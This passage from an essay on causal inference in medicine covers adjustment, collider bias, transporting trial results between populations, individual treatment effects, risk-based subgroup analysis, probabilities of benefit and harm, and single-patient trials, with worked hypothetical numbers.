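Z blocks a path if one of the path's arrows leads out of an attribute in Z. Z also blocks a path if two of the path's arrows point to the same variable, called a collider, and Z includes neither the collider nor any of its effects.

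If Z meets both conditions, the probability of outcome y when everyone gets treatment x is

P(y | do(x)) = Σ P(y | x, z) P(z),

where the sum runs over all the values z of the attributes in Z. The expression do(x) means that someone gives x to the whole population, as opposed to observing the people who happened to get it. With stone size as Z, this formula gives the adjusted rates of 83.3% and 77.9%.

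A patient's diet might also affect whether treatment succeeds. Cartwright would include diet in the description of each test population. Under Pearl's criterion, researchers can ignore it if it had nothing to do with which treatment patients received. Ignoring it keeps the classes larger, which helps with the conflict between narrowness and precision.

The criterion also explains why studying a narrower group can be a mistake. Glymour considers a review, limited to hospital patients, of whether gallbladder inflammation makes diabetes worse. Both conditions can put people in hospital, so being in hospital is a collider. Suppose 1,000 of 10,000 people have an inflamed gallbladder, and severe diabetes affects 10% of those with the inflammation and 10% of those without it. Everyone with either condition goes to hospital, and nobody else does.

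| Group | Inflamed gallbladder: severe diabetes | No inflammation: severe diabetes |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 100 of 1,000 (10%) | 900 of 9,000 (10%) |
| Hospital patients | 100 of 1,000 (10%) | 900 of 900 (100%) |

Among hospital patients, an inflamed gallbladder seems to protect strongly against severe diabetes, although it has no effect on the disease. Pearl's first condition rules out restricting the comparison to hospital patients, because going to hospital is an effect of the inflammation.

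Researchers can't apply the criterion without a graph, and data alone usually don't determine which graph is right. They draw the arrow from stone size to treatment because they know how doctors chose treatments.

### Carrying an effect to another population

Even a correctly estimated effect is an average over a particular group of people. In the kidney stone data, surgery's advantage was larger for small stones than for large ones. The adjusted advantage is 5.4 points for all 700 patients, 4.8 points for the mix of stones among patients who had surgery, and 5.9 points for the mix among those who had PCNL.

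The difference can be much larger between the people in a trial and the patients who later receive the treatment. Suppose a drug raises the recovery rate by 10 percentage points among young people and by 2 points among old people. If 80% of the people in a trial are young, the average effect is 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 2 = 8.4 points. In a population that is only 30% young, the average effect is 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 2 = 4.4 points, so even a sound trial can show almost twice the benefit that this population will get.

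Researchers call this calculation generalizing if the trial's participants come from the target population, and transporting if they don't, as *Bayesian Propensity Score Predictive Inference for Extending Trial Findings to Target Populations* (2026) explains. Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, give a general formula for it. In their example, researchers have run a trial in Los Angeles and want to know the effect in New York, where people are older on average. The transport formula is

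P*(y | do(x)) = Σ P(y | do(x), z) P*(z).

Here z is an age group, and the star marks New York's population. The trial gives the probability of the outcome for each age group, and New York's records give the share of people in each group. The average effect in New York is the formula's result with the treatment minus its result without it.

The formula depends on several assumptions:

- People of the same age would have the same chance of the outcome in both cities if they got the same treatment. Any other difference between the cities must therefore make no difference to the outcome once age and treatment are fixed.
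- The treatment doesn't change the attribute used to group people. If z were blood pressure after treatment, for example, the weights would have to be the shares of New Yorkers who would have each blood pressure under that treatment.
- The trial includes people from every group found in New York.

Choosing the wrong attribute can make the prediction worse. Pearl and Bareinboim imagine that the researchers recorded language skills instead of age. These skills tend to improve with age but don't affect the outcome. Suppose both cities are half young and half old, so the drug from the earlier example has an average effect of 6 points in each. In Los Angeles, 20% of young people and 80% of old people have good language skills. The average effect there is 3.6 points among people with good skills, who are mostly old, and 8.4 points among the rest.

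Now suppose New Yorkers learn languages earlier, so 80% of both age groups have good skills. Weighting the Los Angeles results by New York's language skills gives 0.8 × 3.6 + 0.2 × 8.4, or about 4.6 points. The right answer is 6, the unadjusted Los Angeles result. Comparing language skills in the two cities can't show the researchers whether to adjust, because they also need to know why the skills differ.

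They also have to choose how to measure the effect. If a trial among smokers found that Anna's drug cut their risk from 30% to 15%, runners couldn't get the same 15-point reduction, because their risk is only 5%. The drug could halve the risk in both groups, but *Transporting summary measures of relative effects from randomised trials* (2026) cites a study by Murad and colleagues which found that relative effects, such as halving, often don't carry over between populations with different baseline risks.

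### How much do researchers need to know?

Deaton and Cartwright (2018) argue that a treatment usually works only in combination with other conditions, which they call support factors. For example, many governments pay poor families on condition that their children go to school or visit a clinic, but these payments can't improve children's health where there are no working clinics. In 29 estimates, their effect on school attendance ranged from a fall of 8 percentage points to a rise of 38.

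Deaton and Cartwright accept that researchers can sometimes reweight a trial's results to fit a new population, but they see three limits:

1. The attributes used for reweighting must include all the factors that change the treatment's effect, and no others.
2. Those attributes must take the same values in both settings. A trial in a cold climate contains no data to reweight for the tropics.
3. The same causal relationships must hold in both places.

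They acknowledge that Pearl and Bareinboim's methods cover more cases than simple reweighting. But they object that these methods require a complete and correct account of the causal structure, which randomized trials were supposed to make unnecessary. Researchers can use randomization to estimate an effect without knowing all the other causes of the outcome, but they lose that advantage when they try to apply the result elsewhere.

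The objection is serious, but "complete" seems too strong. To predict the 4.4-point effect, researchers need to know whether anything besides age both changes the drug's effect and differs between the trial and the new population, not everything that affects recovery. Pearl and Bareinboim had already accepted in 2014 that researchers may have only part of the necessary knowledge, but argued that they still need the analysis to understand what they would have to know.

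So far, researchers have spent more effort developing these methods than using them. In *When, why and how are estimated effects transported between populations?*, Manke-Reimers, Brugger and colleagues (2025) found 64 studies published from 2010 to 2024 that had transported an effect. Only 20 mainly aimed to answer a practical question, while the other 44 introduced new methods. Just one of the 20 studies from 2024 was mainly practical. In nine of the 20 practical studies, the researchers had full data on treatments and outcomes in the target population, so they could compare a transported result with what happened there. Another nine had no such data.

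*Integrating RCTs, RWD, and AI/ML* (2025) describes a typical application. In ACTG 175, an American HIV trial, a combination of drugs raised the share of patients who survived two years without a serious event by 13 percentage points. When researchers transported the result to a group of early-stage patients in the United States, the gain fell to 10 points. They could check whether the trial included people like these patients, but they couldn't test the assumption that people who joined the trial would respond like people with the same recorded attributes who didn't.

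According to *Sharp Bounds for Treatment Effect Generalization under Outcome Distribution Shift* (2026), the most commonly discussed way for this assumption to fail is that an unmeasured attribute changes the treatment's effect and is more common in one population than in the other. Researchers can then give a range instead of a single figure. Suppose they think the effect in each age group could be up to 3 points higher or lower in the new population than in the trial. The predicted effect of 4.4 points becomes a range from 1.4 to 7.4, so they can still expect the drug to help on average. If the effects could differ by up to 5 points, the range is −0.6 to 9.4, and the drug might do more harm than good.

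## Can the effect of a treatment on one person be known?

The effect of a treatment on one person can never be observed, even though her outcome can. Suppose a model gives Anna a 28% chance of the event this year. By the end of the year, it will be clear whether she had it, and comparing many such predictions with outcomes will show whether the model is calibrated. But if she takes the preventive drug and stays well, no later record can show whether the drug prevented the event or she would have stayed well without it.

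Researchers instead estimate the conditional average treatment effect for people who share her characteristics, x:

CATE(x) = E[Y(1) − Y(0) | X = x],

where X stands for the recorded characteristics. As with a risk, the answer depends on which characteristics researchers choose.

### One trial, two effects

In a hypothetical trial of a drug to prevent heart attacks, half of the 4,000 participants were randomly chosen to get the drug. Tom, who is 58 and has reduced kidney function, wants to know what the drug would do for him.

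| Group | Heart attacks with the drug | Heart attacks without it | Change in risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 260 of 2,000 (13%) | 360 of 2,000 (18%) | −5 points |
| Under 65 | 80 of 1,000 (8%) | 160 of 1,000 (16%) | −8 points |
| 65 or over | 180 of 1,000 (18%) | 200 of 1,000 (20%) | −2 points |
| Normal kidney function | 160 of 1,600 (10%) | 264 of 1,600 (16.5%) | −6.5 points |
| Reduced kidney function | 100 of 400 (25%) | 96 of 400 (24%) | +1 point |

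The drug lowers Tom's risk of a heart attack by 8 points if we go by his age, but raises it by 1 point if we go by his kidney function. Only 120 participants were both under 65 and had reduced kidney function. Nine of the 60 who got the drug had heart attacks, compared with 12 of the 60 who didn't. That is a reduction of 5 points, but the 95% interval runs from a reduction of about 19 points to an increase of about 9.

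Estimating a treatment's effect takes more data than estimating a rate. A trial has to split each group in two and compare the halves, which makes the interval for an effect about twice as wide as the interval for a single rate in the same number of people. Comparing the effects in two equal subgroups doubles the width again. Suppose the drug lowers everyone's risk of a heart attack from 18% to 13%. A subgroup with 60 people taking the drug and 60 not taking it would still have more heart attacks among those taking it about one time in five.

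Testing many subgroups also produces false findings by chance. The same happens when an expert searches for a favourable class to show a court. *A standardized framework for risk-based assessment of treatment effect heterogeneity* notes that subgroup analyses rarely include enough people, so they can miss or exaggerate real differences.

Broader trials don't solve Tom's problem. *Predictive approaches to heterogeneous treatment effects* points out that making a trial more relevant to people in general makes it less relevant to one patient. When the participants are more varied, the average result covers more people, but it is less clear which of them it describes.

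### Reconciling rival estimates

Chang and colleagues propose viewing a conflict like Tom's as a disagreement between two models and applying the Reconcile procedure. Reconcile normally compares predictions with observed outcomes, but nobody observes effects. They therefore compare each estimate with the difference in outcomes between treated and untreated people in the group where the estimates disagree.

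Suppose a second trial produces the same counts as Tom's, and that estimates within 4 points of each other count as agreeing. The estimates based on age and on kidney function then disagree about two groups. For people of 65 or over with normal kidneys, the age-based estimate is a reduction of 2 points and the kidney-based estimate is a reduction of 6.5. The observed reduction is 4.1, so Reconcile changes the kidney-based estimate to 4.1. For people like Tom, the observed reduction is 5 points, so Reconcile changes the kidney-based estimate from an increase of 1 point to a reduction of 5. Tom's two estimates are now reductions of 8 and 5 points, so they agree and the procedure stops. Both favour the drug, but the correction relies on data from the same kind of small group, and such data couldn't rule out harm before.

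The method assumes that among people with the same recorded characteristics, who gets the treatment is unrelated to their potential outcomes. A randomized trial ensures this. In other data, simply comparing the treatments' outcomes within a group can give the wrong answer even if the assumption holds. If stone size were the only confounder among the 700 kidney stone patients, an estimate that surgery has an advantage of 5.4 points would be correct. But surgery's unadjusted success rate is about 5 points lower than PCNL's, so Reconcile would move the estimate in the wrong direction. Researchers would first have to adjust for stone size within the group, for example by weighting patients. Chang and colleagues describe such a weighting method but do not include it in this step.

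Their main medical example also concerns a slightly different problem, because the risk scores it uses predict heart disease, not the effect of aspirin. For at least 60% of the patients who might receive aspirin to prevent heart disease, the recommendation depended on which of three scores the doctor used.

Chang and colleagues didn't test their proposal on data, but Behzad and colleagues did in 2025, using two datasets. The first had 23,968 records of same-sex twins who weighed less than 2 kg at birth. The "treatment" was being the heavier twin, and the outcome was death in the first year. The second covered 10,391 students in a trial of a programme to encourage a growth mindset in American high schools. They divided the first dataset into 468 subgroups and the second into 173, and trained pairs of models whose estimates of the effects differed. Reconcile finished within 18 rounds every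 time and nearly always eliminated differences of more than 4 points.

This shows that the procedure produces agreement quickly, but it is weaker evidence that the agreed effects are right. The subgroups had only about 51 twins or 60 students on average, so the differences that Reconcile used as its standard were rough estimates. The twins come unusually close to showing both potential outcomes, since each pair has one child with the "treatment" and one without, but the lighter twin's outcome isn't what the heavier twin's would have been at a lower weight.

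### A doctor's credence

Jonathan Fuller proposes that doctors treat a patient's probability as a credence, or degree of belief, partly in response to this gap between groups and individuals. As Devanesan reports, Fuller notes that the risk of a heart attack or stroke ranges from under 1% to over 50% in common groups of patients, and that no tool can narrow it down to the individual. The same worry applies to a trial's average reduction in risk. Fuller thinks a credence also leaves room for clinical experience.

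Devanesan agrees that a doctor who knows nothing else about a patient can reasonably base a credence on the population's average. But Tom's doctor also knows his age and the state of his kidneys, and so still has to choose between estimating a reduction of 8 points and an increase of 1. Appealing to clinical judgment doesn't help without some account of how the doctor should use the evidence.

Devanesan also considers a patient who takes two drugs. Each may help on its own, but together they could help more, cancel out or do harm. Devanesan says there is no rational credence to adopt without evidence about how the drugs interact. That seems too strong, because the patient still has to decide what to take and the doctor may know how similar drugs combine. But Devanesan is right about the main point, that the doctor needs a causal model of how the relevant factors work together. The model matters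 even more for judging effects than for predicting outcomes, because a doctor who predicts poorly can learn from what happens to patients, while one who is wrong about a drug's effect may credit the drug with every recovery.

### Grouping patients by risk

Kent, van Klaveren and colleagues (2020), in *Methods for Evaluation of medical prediction Models, Tests And Biomarkers*, observe that evidence-based medicine has traditionally used the whole trial population as the reference class, partly because subgroup analyses are so unreliable. They helped to write the PATH statement, guidance from an American expert panel that appeared in 2020. For treatments that work overall, it recommends a risk-based analysis:

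1. Predict each participant's risk of the outcome from many characteristics at once, preferably with an established model.
2. Divide the participants by predicted risk, for example into quarters.
3. Compare treated and untreated people within each quarter, and report both the absolute and the relative difference.

The main reason is that a treatment with the same relative effect on everyone prevents more harm in people at higher risk. If Anna's drug halves everyone's risk, her doctor can estimate the benefit without a separate trial of smokers who run, but must still choose a figure for her risk. Combining many characteristics also helps because ordinary subgroups divide patients by one characteristic at a time, although risk factors often cluster in the same patients. *Beyond One-Variable-at-a-Time Subgroup Analyses* explains this problem in applying the method to a stroke trial.

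The alternative is effect modelling, which estimates how each characteristic changes the treatment's effect. The PATH statement recommends this mainly when there is already good evidence that particular characteristics change the effect, because when many are tested, chance patterns can easily look like real differences.

Selby, Maas and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Modeling of Heterogeneous Treatment Effects in RCTs*, evaluated 65 reports that cited the statement and covered 162 trials. They judged 20 of the 23 claims from risk-based analyses that effects differed between patients (87%) to be credible, but only 10 of the 31 from effect models (32%). Nine of those 10 came from models that researchers had tested on separate groups of patients.

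Part of this gap comes from the scoring, which favours analyses that test one characteristic with strong prior support. A risk score counts as one characteristic even though it combines several. Two of the reviewers had also helped produce the PATH statement. Conflicting results are better evidence that effect models are unreliable. Two teams used the same type of algorithm on data from the same two blood pressure trials, but only one found that the effect differed between patients. In another study, even changing the random seed altered the findings.

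The reviewers thought 24 of the 65 reports found credible differences large enough to change treatment. In one trial, the drug apixaban roughly halved the rate of blood clots in people with cancer, but the 67% of participants whose predicted risk was below 8% got no benefit and had more bleeding.

Risk isn't always the right way to group patients, however. In one trial, implanted defibrillators reduced deaths mainly among people in the third and fourth fifths of predicted risk. In trials of corticosteroids for pneumonia, the benefit depended heavily on C-reactive protein, a marker of inflammation that the risk model left out. Grouping by risk could also mislead Tom, because the people in his trial with reduced kidney function had the highest risk, but the drug didn't seem to help them.

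### How many people benefit?

Even a perfect estimate of an average effect doesn't show how many people a treatment helps. Suppose 60% of patients recover with a treatment and 50% recover without it. The treatment may help 10% and harm nobody, or it may help 50% and harm 40%:

| Type of patient | Smallest possible benefit | Largest possible benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Recovers only with treatment | 10% | 50% |
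| Recovers only without treatment | 0% | 40% |
| Recovers either way | 50% | 10% |
| Doesn't recover either way | 40% | 0% |

Both columns give recovery rates of 60% and 50%. In general, if p is the recovery rate with treatment and q is the rate without it, then

max(0, p − q) ≤ share who benefit ≤ min(p, 1 − q).

A larger trial would measure p and q more precisely but wouldn't narrow this range. Doctors often say that a treatment like this one must be given to ten people to help one, because 1/0.1 = 10. Mueller and Pearl (2022), in *Personalized Decision Making*, point out that this is correct only if the treatment harms nobody. Otherwise, treating as few as two people could be enough to help one.

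Data on what happens when people choose for themselves can narrow the range. Suppose half of the patients choose the treatment and 80% of them recover, while 70% of those who decline it recover. The overall recovery rate is then 75%, compared with 50% if nobody gets the treatment. At least 25% of patients must therefore recover when they have a choice but not when nobody gets the treatment. These patients chose the treatment and benefited from it, so the share who benefit is between 25% and 50%. Because the average effect is still 10 points, the treatment must harm at least 15% of patients.

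Jin Tian and Pearl had worked out the full limits in 2000, in *Probabilities of Causation*:

max(0, p − q, r − q, p − r) ≤ share who benefit ≤ min(p, 1 − q, m, p − q + 1 − m).

Here r is the recovery rate when people choose whether to take the treatment, and m is the share of people who chose the treatment and recovered or declined it and didn't recover. Everyone who benefits from the treatment falls into one of those two groups, so the share who benefit can't exceed m.

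Mueller and Pearl's main example is a hypothetical drug for a deadly disease. In a trial, 49% of each sex survive with the drug and 21% without it. When people can choose, 70% of each sex take it. Among women, 27% of those who take it survive, compared with 70% of those who decline it. Among men, 70% survive whether or not they take it.

Of all men, 70% choose the drug and 70% of those survive, so 49% of all men choose it and survive. That equals the survival rate when every man gets the drug, so none of the men who decline it would have survived on it. But 70% of the men who decline it survive, so the drug would have killed 0.3 × 0.7, or 21%, of all men. By the same reasoning, no man who chooses the drug would have survived without it, so it saves 49% of all men. For women, the same calculation shows that the drug benefits 28% and harms none. Mueller and Pearl chose these figures to give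 exact answers and acknowledge that real data usually give only a range.

### Do decisions depend on it?

*Personalised Decision-Making without Counterfactuals* (Dawid and Senn, 2023) calls this approach "dangerously misguided". Dawid and Senn argue that a doctor should choose the treatment with the better expected outcome for patients with the same known characteristics, which requires only the conditional average treatment effect. If the doctor knows only that the patient is a man, the patient's chance of surviving is 49% with the drug and 21% without it, so the doctor should give him the drug.

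Suppose the doctor wants to avoid doing harm and gives a drug only if it is at least three times as likely to save a patient as to kill him. The drug saves 49% of men and kills 21%, a ratio of 2.3, so the doctor withholds it. Men's survival then falls from 49% to 21%. Sarvet and Stensrud make the more general point in *Perspectives on harm in personalized medicine* (2023) that if the outcome is death, policies that give special weight to this kind of harm will usually lead to more deaths.

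Mueller and Pearl reply in effect that averages hide risks that matter to individuals. They imagine a drug that leaves the survival rate at 90%. It might affect nobody, or it might save 10% of patients and kill another 10%, and they think patients would view these possibilities very differently. But a patient who can't tell which group they are in has a 90% chance of surviving either way. If survival is all that matters, Dawid and Senn are right that the difference shouldn't affect the patient's decision. It could still matter to someone who thinks killing a patient is worse than failing to save one. It also matters for research, because a test to identify the people the drug kills would save lives only if there were such people.

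In the invented example, the men's preferences provide that test. If doctors gave the drug only to men who wanted it, 70% of men would survive. Dawid and Senn would recommend the same policy, because the average effect is positive among men who want the drug and negative among those who don't. *Rejoinder to "Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine"* (2024) argues that Mueller and Pearl's approach seemed better only because they left the data on people's choices out of the other approach. It reports a proof that the two approaches always give the same answer about whether a treatment is harmful if they use the same information.

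Tian and Pearl's example of Mr B shows how useful that information can be. Mr B survived a disease without taking a certain drug and is now considering it for pain relief. Only 0.2% of people who chose the drug died, but 1.6% of those assigned it in a randomized trial did. If half of patients choose the drug, then 3% of those who avoid it, as Mr B did, would die if they took it, since 3% and 0.2% average 1.6%. Tian and Pearl calculate that Mr B's risk could be as high as 3.1%, almost twice the trial's figure.

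Such calculations assume that both studies cover the same kind of people and that the drug works the same way whether a person chooses it or a researcher assigns it. Dawid and Senn doubt that these assumptions often hold. They cite TARGET, an arthritis study in which some centres compared the drug lumiracoxib with naproxen and others compared it with ibuprofen. Although the protocols were nearly identical, the two sets of patients differed at the start, and outcomes differed between the sets even among patients who took lumiracoxib. Mueller and Pearl accept that taking part in a trial can create fears and expectations that change how patients respond.

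### Trials on one patient

Some patients can try both options at different times. This works best if the condition is long-lasting and fairly stable, the treatment acts and wears off quickly, and the outcome can recur. Chronic pain may meet these criteria. Tom's heart attack and the deadly disease don't, because nobody can repeat the same years with the other treatment.

Suppose a patient with chronic pain takes a drug for one week and a placebo for another, in random order, and repeats this for several pairs of weeks without knowing which is which. The difference between the average pain scores estimates the drug's effect on this patient. But pain varies from week to week anyway, so a few pairs may say little. Under standard assumptions, the best estimate gives the patient's own result a weight of

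w = τ² / (τ² + 2σ²/k)

and gives the remaining weight to the average effect in other patients. Here k is the number of pairs, σ (sigma) is the standard deviation of one patient's scores from week to week, and τ (tau) is the standard deviation of the true effect between patients.

If τ is 1 point and σ is 2 points, the weight is 20% after two pairs, 50% after eight and 80% after 32. Suppose the drug lowers pain by 1 point in the average patient but by 3 points in this patient's own trial. The best estimate is a reduction of 1.4 points after two pairs and 2 points after eight. This is the same conflict between narrowness and precision, with this patient's weeks as the narrow class and other patients as the broad one.

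If patients hardly differ in their response, τ is close to 0 and the average is the better guide even for the person in the trial. Dawid and Senn describe a study in which each participant took each of two versions of a drug twice. The repetition let the researchers check whether the difference in absorption between the versions was consistent within each person. They found no evidence that this difference varied from person to person, so the average across all participants was a better estimate for each participant than that person's own measurements.

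A single-patient trial estimates a treatment's average effect over the weeks of the trial, but it doesn't reveal both potential outcomes for any one week. The patient has to assume that later weeks will be similar to those in the trial. If the illness progresses or the patient starts another drug, that assumption may fail and the trial may need repeating.
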